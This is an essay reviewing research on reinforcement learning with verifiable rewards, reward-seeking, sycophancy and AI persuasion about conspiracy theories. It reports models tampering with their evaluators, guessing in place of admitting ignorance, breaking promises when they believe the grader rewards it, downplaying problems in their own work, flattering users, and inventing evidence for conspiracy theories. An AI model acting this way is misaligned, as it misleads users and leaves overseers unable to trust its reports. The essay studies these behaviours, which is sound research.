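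Training makes a gap in the reward worse only if the model can find it. Lambert says that developers can do without a learned reward model in mathematics and coding because models in those domains are robust to over-optimisation. This fits the evidence on random errors in the reward, which mostly cancel out. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards.

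Systematic errors in tests can severely damage a model's performance. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, a check that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another experiment, a small model that could alter the program evaluating it ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Ordinary leaky tests can be much less harmful. In one case they inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had almost no effect on accuracy on new problems.

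A model's developer can keep some tests out of training and out of the model's reach. Passing those tests is stronger evidence that the code works, because the model has had no chance to adapt to them. Most people who use AI-written code cannot see which tests the developer held back, so they have to write their own or trust what the developer tells them.

### Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

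A reward of this kind can also teach a model to hide its ignorance. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions under two scoring systems. In the two-way system, a correct answer earned +1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earned −1. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, which is better than the −1 for admitting ignorance, so the model should always guess. In the three-way system, "I don't know" earned 0, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more likely than not to be right.

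The models behaved much as expected from the arithmetic. Under two-way scoring, one that could consult retrieved documents answered 60.3% of the questions correctly and 39.5% wrongly, and hardly ever declined. Three-way scoring lowered the share of correct answers slightly, to 56.6%, but halved the share of wrong ones, to 19.4%. Someone who believed every answer the model gave would have been right about 60% of the time under two-way scoring and 74% under three-way scoring, so the model with the higher accuracy score is the worse one to rely on if you can't check its answers.

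In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Tu, Wu and colleagues compared how many factual questions models left unanswered. A mid-sized model skipped 1,136 questions, while a version trained with reinforcement learning skipped 103. On the questions both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10%. But a version trained only to imitate written-out reasoning skipped 102, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the drop in skipped questions. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, skipped 81 questions, compared with 480 for its predecessor, but it was more accurate on the questions both attempted and better at judging its own confidence.

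Tu and colleagues also found that some well-known gains from verifiable rewards shrank or disappeared in fairer comparisons. Researchers had sometimes given the trained model more attempts than the untrained one, or used test questions that had leaked into the training data. Tu and colleagues still consider the method effective on checkable tasks, but they object that developers often report the gain in accuracy without the rise in overconfidence.

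### Models that aim at the score

A model that solves problems to help the user and a model that solves them to score well may write the same code for years, until the score and the user's interests conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.

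The researchers measured this by changing the model's beliefs. They took copies of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained each one further on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

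A copy from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training made the model's honesty depend much more on which behavior it believed the grader rewarded. These copies had no safety training, so the result does not describe the o3 that people use. The trend was clearer on some tasks than on others.

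In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a single model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that verifiable rewards don't always produce reward-seeking.

Models may differ partly because some had more varied training. A trick that exploits one kind of programming test helps only with that kind, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps almost everywhere. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more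 or less common during training. They want these measurements to provide a common test for arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

If more varied training encourages reward-seeking, adding more kinds of test will close some gaps but also strengthen the model's habit of looking for what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model is least predictable when nobody is grading it, or when the grader is easy to fool. A model giving moral advice to a user is in roughly that position. The argument is plausible, but their experiments covered coding and honesty tasks, and nobody has shown that reward-seeking learned from tests makes a model's moral advice worse.

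According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as downplaying problems with their work. Users who don't read AI-written code often rely on the model's summary of what it did, and test suites don't check that summary.

### Rubrics and model judges

Developers would like to check essays, medical advice and answers to policy questions as easily as a test suite checks code. One approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another AI model judge whether an answer meets each one. In the version that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, the judge scores each criterion 1 if it is met and 0 if not, and the reward comes from a weighted sum of these scores.

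If the question is whether burglaries rose last year, a rubric might give 3 points for quoting the police figure, 2 for saying that many burglaries go unreported, and −4 for blaming a political party without evidence. An answer that quotes the figure and blames the mayor's party without evidence would score −1. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a checklist can give partial credit, while a single yes-or-no verdict gives the same mark to an answer that meets most of the requirements and one that meets none.

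The rubric still contains the contested part of the question. Someone decided that blaming a party deserves −4, and someone else may think an answer that never mentions the mayor's policies is evasive. Using a rubric instead of a reward model replaces the raters' opinions with those of whoever wrote the rubric, but a rubric is easier to argue about because people can read it.

Model judges also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics problems, a simple rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while a model judge accepted 33.6% of them. In another study, a judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Nine leading models together had the statistical weight of about two independent votes, the same problem Goldman described with disciples.

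*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, training "is robust to erroneous rewards". The paper compares each judge with a stronger "golden" judge, but notes that a verdict can match the stronger judge's and still be wrong. Researchers can measure a judge's errors on mathematics because they already know the answers, but on moral questions they can only compare its verdicts with those of other judges, or of people who disagree.

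Models learn to exploit judges as well as tests. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other AI systems for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first two rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations worked better, though they also had to include harmless systems in training to keep false alarms rare.

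*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a training stage that rewarded the shortest reasoning and used a judge that saw only the final answer. The average length of the model's hidden reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score went up. The developers tried mixing verifiable rewards back in, but that didn't work. In 35–49% of the groups of answers with a pass-or-fail check, every answer got the same score, so those groups taught the model nothing, while every group that the judge scored stayed in the training. The developers left this stage out of the model they released.

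A more promising method is to find the checkable parts of an open-ended answer. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a writer model to produce short biographies and a critic model to pick out the claim most likely to be wrong. An outside program then compared that claim with Wikipedia, and the critic earned the reward if the claim was false, while the writer earned it if the claim was correct. For eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts were correct, compared with 72.3% after training on a general reward model. The method did slightly better than checking every fact, with less than a fifth as many checks.

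This works because Wikipedia has the facts. The same method could catch an invented crime figure in a political answer, but it can't check whether the crime matters more than the cost of preventing it. Some other attempts to extend verifiable rewards have stayed closer to easily checked tasks than their names suggest. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that several of them used only reference answers of about ten words.

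### Do the gains carry over?

A model that learns to reason well about programs may also reason well about everything else. Yin and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training copies of the same small model on 5,000 questions each, varying only the questions and the kind of reward. One copy trained on mathematics with a rule-based check, and another trained on open-ended conversation with a reward model.

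The two copies scored nearly the same on a standard mathematics test, 79.8% and 79.2%, compared with 71.6% for the original model. The copy trained on conversation had never seen a reference answer. On one test of conversation, the original model won 4.3% of comparisons with a rival system, the mathematics copy won 29.9%, and the conversation copy won 61.2%. Training on checkable problems therefore improved the model's conversation about half as much as training on conversation did.

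Another AI model judged the conversations, so the score measures how much that judge liked the answers. This gives an obvious advantage to a copy trained to please a preference model. Yin and colleagues found that the gap remained on a second test that controlled for length and formatting, but nobody measured whether the advice was true or wise. Indirect calibration, in Nguyen's sense, would require a link between a model's success on mathematics and the quality of its advice. The experiment does not show such a link, because it measures the quality of conversation by a judge's preference.

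### Programmers who can't check

All of this assumes that someone can still read the code, write a new test and see that the old one missed something. People learn these skills mainly by writing and fixing programs themselves.

In a randomised trial published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

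Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who handed over the work. But they chose how to use it, so the keener learners may have asked more questions. The trial was also short and measured how well people learned something new, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers forget what they know. The more immediate worry is that beginners who rely on AI never learn to check its work, leaving fewer people who can do so once the experienced programmers retire.

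Such people are still needed when an AI system writes the tests as well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of software repairs in which 61.9% of AI-written tests were defective, in that they rejected the known correct fix. When a program fails an AI-written test, somebody has to work out whether the program or the test is wrong.

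## Experiments on how people take AI advice on objective and subjective questions

In an experiment with 1,510 Americans, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar decisions after talking to a chatbot, even though it favoured each user's side. The experiment tested the concern that, if training pushes chatbots to agree with their users, consulting one might make people more extreme. For example, a cautious saver who asks about shares might read that caution is wise and invest even less.

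### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Each participant faced ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The set included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, estimating a tax bill, sharing money with a stranger, and rating a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from earlier research, so they could not pick decisions that would make chatbots look especially good or bad.

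Each decision went as follows:

1. The participant read the task and said which way they were leaning, for example towards savings or towards shares.
2. A random draw sent them straight to the decision, to a standard chatbot, or to a more sycophantic one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.
3. Anyone who got a chatbot talked to it for about three minutes, starting from a ready-made message that stated their leaning.
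4. The participant made the final decision and said how sure they were.

The standard chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning.

To see what this did to decisions, the researchers measured the gap between the average choice of people leaning up (towards more shares, say) and people leaning down. They expressed it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's choices on that task normally spread. Without a chatbot the gap was 1.03. The standard chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103, so

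$$\text{change in gap} = -0.113 - 0.103 \approx -0.22$$

The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth.

For example, in one conversation, a participant was leaning towards taking more paid counting jobs at 25 cents each. The chatbot worked out that 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes of steady counting and pay $5. It suggested choosing a number the participant could finish even if the work became tedious, and the participant took 10.

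Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted that the gap would shrink as much as it did. They had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have pushed their forecasts toward a wider gap. Their forecasts also concerned a slightly different measure, which uses people's stated certainty instead of their choice on the three yes-or-no tasks, but the gap shrank on that measure too, by 0.13.

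### Why flattery didn't drive people apart

The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. With this chatbot, the gap between participants shrank by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. The extra flattery therefore cancelled the convergence, but it didn't leave people further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

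The more sycophantic chatbot made people more confident that the right choice lay on the side they had started on, widening the gap in confidence by 0.12 standard deviations. The standard chatbot had no clear effect on this gap. Someone could therefore make the same choice they would have made alone but be harder to talk out of it afterwards.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the standard chatbot made people's choices more similar because it gave them information. More than a third of its arguments still went against the user's leaning, and choices converged more in conversations where it raised more opposing arguments or stated more facts. These are only correlations, because users steer their own conversations.

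The researchers also theorize that the slant did so little damage because people allow for it. An employer who knows that job references are always glowing will read "competent" as faint praise. Similarly, a user who expects about 60% of a chatbot's arguments to be supportive may treat 60% as neutral and 50% as a warning. If the chatbot flatters more than the user expects, the user won't fully correct for it.

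If the theory is right, experienced users should cope better. The gap did shrink more among people who used AI at least weekly, by 0.26 compared with 0.10 for everyone else. But weekly users also found the conversations more useful, so they may trust chatbots more and follow them more readily. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from their being better at recognizing flattery.

### Flattery in personal quarrels

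Stanford computer scientists published a study of personal disputes in *Science* in March 2026, and its findings look much more worrying. People who got overly agreeable advice became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic (Stanford, 2026). Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that they were also less likely to apologise, and that chatbots were on average 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user's point of view.

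The two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the Stanford experiment compared an agreeable AI with a challenging one, not with having no AI at all. It shows that people are less willing to make up after an agreeable conversation than after a challenging one, but not that they are less willing than if they had never asked an AI. The two experiments agree on the effect of making an AI more flattering.

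The subject probably matters too. A chatbot can give a saver useful information about risk, or calculate what a wage adds up to. For a quarrel, it has only one person's account and few outside facts to offer. If information is what brought people's choices closer together in the 30 decisions, there may be little to offset the chatbot's flattery when someone asks about an argument with a flatmate.

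The findings also seem to conflict on whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots. Cheng (2025), an early version of the Stanford paper, concludes that people are drawn to unquestioning validation, which gives them a reason to rely on sycophantic models and developers a reason to train them. In the other experiment, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and both findings could be true if people like agreement up to a point and standard chatbots are already close to that point. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. Each model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but sycophancy had not increased since 2024.

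### Is the influence the same on both kinds of question?

Seven of the 30 tasks were objective, meaning they had a correct answer, such as the tax bill. The other 23 depended at least partly on what the participant wanted. The gap shrank by 0.18 on the objective tasks and 0.13 on the subjective ones. If the true effect were the same for both kinds of task, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance more than half the time (*p* = 0.54).

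It is tempting to conclude that chatbots influence people equally on both, but the data are too imprecise for that. The two estimates have standard errors of 0.080 and 0.042, so treating them as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.080^2 + 0.042^2} \approx 0.090$$

The observed difference was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.18. If we take the subjective estimate as exact, the true effect on objective tasks could be anything from almost zero to nearly three times the subjective effect. The experiment would have needed about four times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the subjective effect. The real uncertainty is greater, because the standard errors account for variation between participants but not between tasks. There were only seven objective tasks, and a different seven might have given a different result.

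The data support the more modest claim that the standard chatbot, on average, brought people's answers closer together on subjective tasks, even though those tasks have no correct answer to converge on. The interval for these tasks runs from a shrinkage of 0.04 to one of 0.21. This contradicts the experts, who on average expected the chatbot to push answers apart.

The evidence is weaker for the eight tasks with a moral side, such as giving to a stranger or redistributing a prize. The estimated shrinkage is 0.07, but the interval includes both a shrinkage of 0.21 and a widening of 0.07, so it is unclear from these data whether the chatbot made people's moral decisions more similar.

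Subjective questions also aren't necessarily contested. One of the subjective tasks was to say how much you would pay for two bags of coffee. The task about inflation policy was among the most political, and the policy was hypothetical. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity. They mention a study of four polarising political issues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes, though openly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic ones sometimes did.

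### Influence is measurable everywhere, improvement is not

On the seven objective tasks, talking to the standard chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. That is a good reason to welcome its influence on the tax question, where anyone who doubts the chatbot can work out the tax from the schedule and see that people got closer to the right figure.

No such test exists for dividing the prize. Suppose one person wants to give the losing contestant almost nothing and another wants to split the money, and after talking to the chatbot both move towards giving the loser a third. They may each have learned of a consideration they had overlooked, or both may have drifted towards whatever the model usually suggests, and the measured effect on their choices would be the same either way.

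Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that today's AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment". They have shown this for the objective tasks, where errors fell. On the other 23 tasks, people's choices converged and people felt surer of them, but this could also happen if everyone had moved towards the same mistake.

Feeling certain about an answer is a poor substitute for checking it. The standard chatbot raised people's certainty by similar amounts on objective and subjective tasks, 0.14 and 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot raised it by 0.19 on subjective tasks. Yet on objective tasks, where answers can be checked, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by 0.10 in one analysis and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 in another. If people judged the two chatbots by how certain they felt afterwards, they would choose the one that gave them less information.

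### When the advice is wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. To rule out the possibility that the advice was helping, they chose questions that the AI model they used almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

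The fourth experiment, with 843 people, was typical. Half the participants had money at stake, gaining 10 cents for a correct answer, losing 10 cents for a wrong one and getting nothing for saying "I don't know".

| | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
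| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People with access to AI almost never answered "I don't know". Access also reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 11%, so people missed questions they would have got right on their own. With money at stake, the results work out to a loss of about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it.

Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. When the researchers displayed it automatically, as search engines now do with AI summaries, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% with no money at stake. Also with no money at stake, AI access in one experiment raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

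With the small payments, people who had AI asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this in three experiments. People seem to have had some doubts about the advice but did not bother to act on them until an error would cost them money.

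Following the advice could be sensible delegation even though it was usually wrong, because the participants didn't know it was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the errors rule this out, but someone who has found chatbots reliable on film trivia has a decent reason to accept one more answer, and newer models did get several of the six questions right. The experiments tested this reasonable habit in a situation designed to make it fail. They show how far people will follow bad advice but not how often they receive it, and nobody has yet repeated them with advice that is usually right.

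The confidence is harder to excuse. The questions were also checkable, since anyone could have settled them by finding a picture from the film. The researchers did not record whether people looked anything up, but the results suggest that few found the right answer that way.

This result differs from that of the 30-decision experiment, in which AI made people more accurate, probably because the advice there was ordinary and the advice here was wrong by design. Confidence rose in both experiments, so users who feel surer after consulting a chatbot cannot tell from that whether its advice was wrong.

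### Trust carried over from other tasks

People who can't judge an answer may judge its source instead, and their opinion of the source may come from quite different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use what appeared to be a single AI assistant for three tasks. They scripted it to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures.

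Each person did ten rounds of each job, with the jobs in random order, for a total of 7,200 rounds across all participants. In each round they chose whether to answer or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one job started the next job 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this could be temperament, because a person who trusts machines will give high estimates both times. But temperament can't explain why people also started higher when the assistant had actually been more accurate on the previous job, because the order of the jobs was random. The effect of actual accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's own estimates, as you would expect if accuracy worked by changing those estimates.

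Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. If you know nothing about a system's travel planning, its success with pictures is some evidence that it was built well. How much trust should carry over depends on how strongly the system's abilities are correlated, and in this study a script had fixed those abilities in advance.

People were also slow to correct their first impressions. A rational estimate should move after each answer by

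$$\text{step} = \frac{\text{outcome} - \text{current estimate}}{n_0 + t}$$

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, and *n*₀ is the number of past answers that the person's starting opinion is worth. The researchers worked out *n*₀ by asking people how much a single right or wrong answer would change their minds. On average, people then moved about half as far as the formula requires.

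Suppose you start the grammar job believing that the assistant is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if you had already seen it get seven out of ten answers right. It then gets three out of ten right. The formula gives a new estimate of 50%, because seven plus three makes 10 correct answers out of 20. If you update half as much as the formula says, you end up at about 60%. You still think the assistant is right more often than not, although its true rate is 30% and you saw the correct answer every time.

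People were slow to revise their opinion of the assistant in this experiment, while in the film experiments they accepted the AI's answers straight away. These results are compatible because revising an opinion of a source takes longer than accepting an answer, and people go on accepting answers in the meantime. In this experiment, people were more likely to let the assistant answer the higher they estimated its accuracy, and less likely the more they trusted themselves.

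None of the three jobs was political, so applying these results to politics is an inference, though a plausible one. Someone whose chatbot has fixed their spreadsheets for a year may well already think well of the chatbot when they ask it about tax policy. And on a question of values, no correct answer will appear at the end of the round, so even the slow correction in this experiment would be missing. However, people may see politics as a separate matter and give no weight to the chatbot's record with spreadsheets.

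### What people say they trust

Survey answers suggest that people do distinguish between topics, though not along the lines one might expect. In December 2025, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 adults how far they trusted information from chatbots. The figures are the shares who trusted it at least somewhat:

| Topic | Share trusting chatbots |
|---|---|
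| Public services | 71% |
| Climate change | 70% |
| Legal matters | 69% |
| Health | 67% |
| Elections | 63% |
| Personal relationships | 38% |

Trust in AI advice doesn't fall much when a topic is politically contested. It is about the same for climate change as for public services. It falls much more for personal relationships, which are rarely contested but are among the hardest subjects to check. People's caution is therefore more closely related to whether a question can be checked than to whether it is political.

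The election figure may be weak evidence about political judgment, because "information about elections" includes where to vote and when the polls close. The sample was also unusually familiar with chatbots. About 93% had used one, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them across all six topics, including relationships. This could be because trust spread from everyday tasks to everything else or because trusting people used chatbots more, and a single survey isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

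People's stated trust in AI may not predict how much its advice influences them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keener to consult a chatbot about tasks with a correct answer than about moral ones, which roughly matches the British survey. But the conversations still changed their choices on subjective tasks. People who are reluctant to ask a chatbot can still be influenced if they do ask, or if an answer appears on the screen unprompted.

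### When mistakes are hard to see

Someone's opinion of a system can also change while the system stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, kept a system's accuracy at 80% for three rounds and asked people after each one how accurate they thought it was.

In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed photographs in which the system had supposedly marked every human face, so any face it missed was clearly a mistake. By the third round, they rated the system as less accurate than they had in the first.

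In the second experiment, 144 people reviewed extracts from history and computer science textbooks. They saw the system's guess at the subject and the five words that had counted most towards it. Which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion. This time, their estimates of the system's accuracy rose in every round. In a third experiment, 94 people from a university computing department reviewed the extracts in varying order, and their estimates were also higher at the end than at the start.

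Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people in the textbook experiments gradually adopted the system's idea of a good answer. If so, people who get advice from a chatbot on matters of opinion could come to think it has good judgment just because they have used it for a while.

The experiments don't establish this. One used pictures and the others used text, and the guess at the subject was plainly right or wrong in every case. Estimates also rose among people who believed the system would never learn from their answers, so the chance to shape it can't be the whole explanation. The abstract reports that correcting objective errors also reduced trust, but the first experiment's test of trust found no significant effect. It did find that people who had to redraw the boxes around faces thought the system had deteriorated more than people who only marked its output right or wrong did. A better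 test would keep the material the same and vary only whether the answers were a matter of opinion.

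## AI conversations about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes when they can, because the theories are contested but largely checkable. For example, some people believe governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Believers and sceptics disagree about what counts as evidence, since a believer can dismiss any official record as part of the plot. But if a chatbot invents a document or a laboratory result to support the theory, anyone can find out that it doesn't exist.

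Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked why conspiracy beliefs are so persistent. Influential theories hold that these beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence. The other possibility was that believers had never heard good enough counterevidence to their own reasons. In the study, believers described their theory to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which argued against it point by point, while a control group discussed something unrelated.

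In corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,044 believers. The effect was still there two months later and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

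The correction followed a formal warning from the journal *Science*. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two independent experiments, so it is probably sound.

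Even so, these experiments couldn't show whether people changed their minds because the evidence was true or because a chatbot fluently presented a lot of it. To find out, researchers need to test a chatbot that argues for the conspiracy theory.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each went roughly as follows:

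1. The participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people between 25 and 75 could continue.
2. A random draw gave them a chatbot with instructions to argue either for the theory or against it.
3. They talked to it, typically for five to ten minutes, and rated their confidence again.
4. Anyone whose chatbot had argued for the theory then learned that it might have lied, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted its false claims.

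In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An AI fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading someone.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Participants' average confidence in their theory started at 55. It fell by 12.1 points among people who heard the case against the theory and rose by 13.6 among people who heard the case for it. The difference in size between these two changes could easily be chance. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, confidence fell by 12.9 points in the first group and rose by 11.9 in the second. The safeguards made little difference because the ordinary model, like the altered one, tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

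One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals to control behaviour. GPT-4o supported the idea with fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After the second chatbot explained that aircraft trails are condensation, the participant's confidence dropped to 10%.

People also preferred the chatbot that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated it higher for telling them things they had not heard before (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14 for the debunking chatbot) and for the strength of its arguments (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). They found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but by more after the misleading one: 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37. (The paper also contains a sentence saying that people rated the debunking chatbots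 higher across all four experiments. This contradicts its abstract and its discussion, and is probably a slip.)

Participants may have preferred the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy theory partly because it agreed with them. They had picked theories they found partly believable, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgment. True answers may also be less surprising than invented ones. A user who judged the chatbots by how informative they seemed would have chosen the wrong one.

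Debunking produced more of the largest changes in belief than promotion did, a difference that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Debunking led a few people to abandon a theory almost completely, while promotion more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it.

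The corrections also worked well. In the first experiment, they lowered confidence by 19.2 points, leaving people about six points more sceptical than when they started. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory kept their new scepticism after a corrective conversation.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The second chatbot had the full transcript and the first one's secret instructions, and it spoke to people within minutes, just after they had learned that they had probably been exposed to false claims. Misled users outside an experiment rarely get any of that. The correction also came from an AI system, and participants may have accepted it for much the same reasons that they accepted the lies.

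### Instructing the model to be accurate

The third experiment repeated the second, except that the instructions required the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering confidence by 11.0 points. But promoting the theory raised confidence by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9.

Part of the reason is that the model often failed to argue for the theory at all. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote one, it didn't, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered confidence by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.6, the average *x* in the other conversations must satisfy

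$$0.852\,x - 0.148 \times 14.4 = 4.6$$

which gives *x* ≈ 7.9, or about two-thirds of the original effect. Costello and colleagues credit the improvement largely to the model's failure to comply, but on these figures weaker arguments contributed about as much.

The remaining effect is a problem for efforts to make chatbots safe by checking their claims one at a time. A chatbot could say that the US military seeded clouds during the Vietnam War and that aircraft leave long white trails, and let the user conclude that the trails are a weapon. Both claims would pass a fact-check. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a conspiracy theory raised confidence in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments.

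The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models at the time. The models kept their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
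| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. People who talked to it became more sceptical, even though it was instructed to make them believe the theory. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but three of the four had not done so.

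The share of claims that were false was about half as high for Claude as for Grok or Gemini, yet Claude shifted participants' beliefs at least as much. If participants had noticed the false claims and trusted the chatbot less because of them, you would expect the models with the highest share of false claims to be by far the least persuasive.

### What people would say in public

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking had a much larger effect than promotion on what people would post. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by only about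 nine points, which was not quite statistically significant. Promotion by Gemini produced no clear change.

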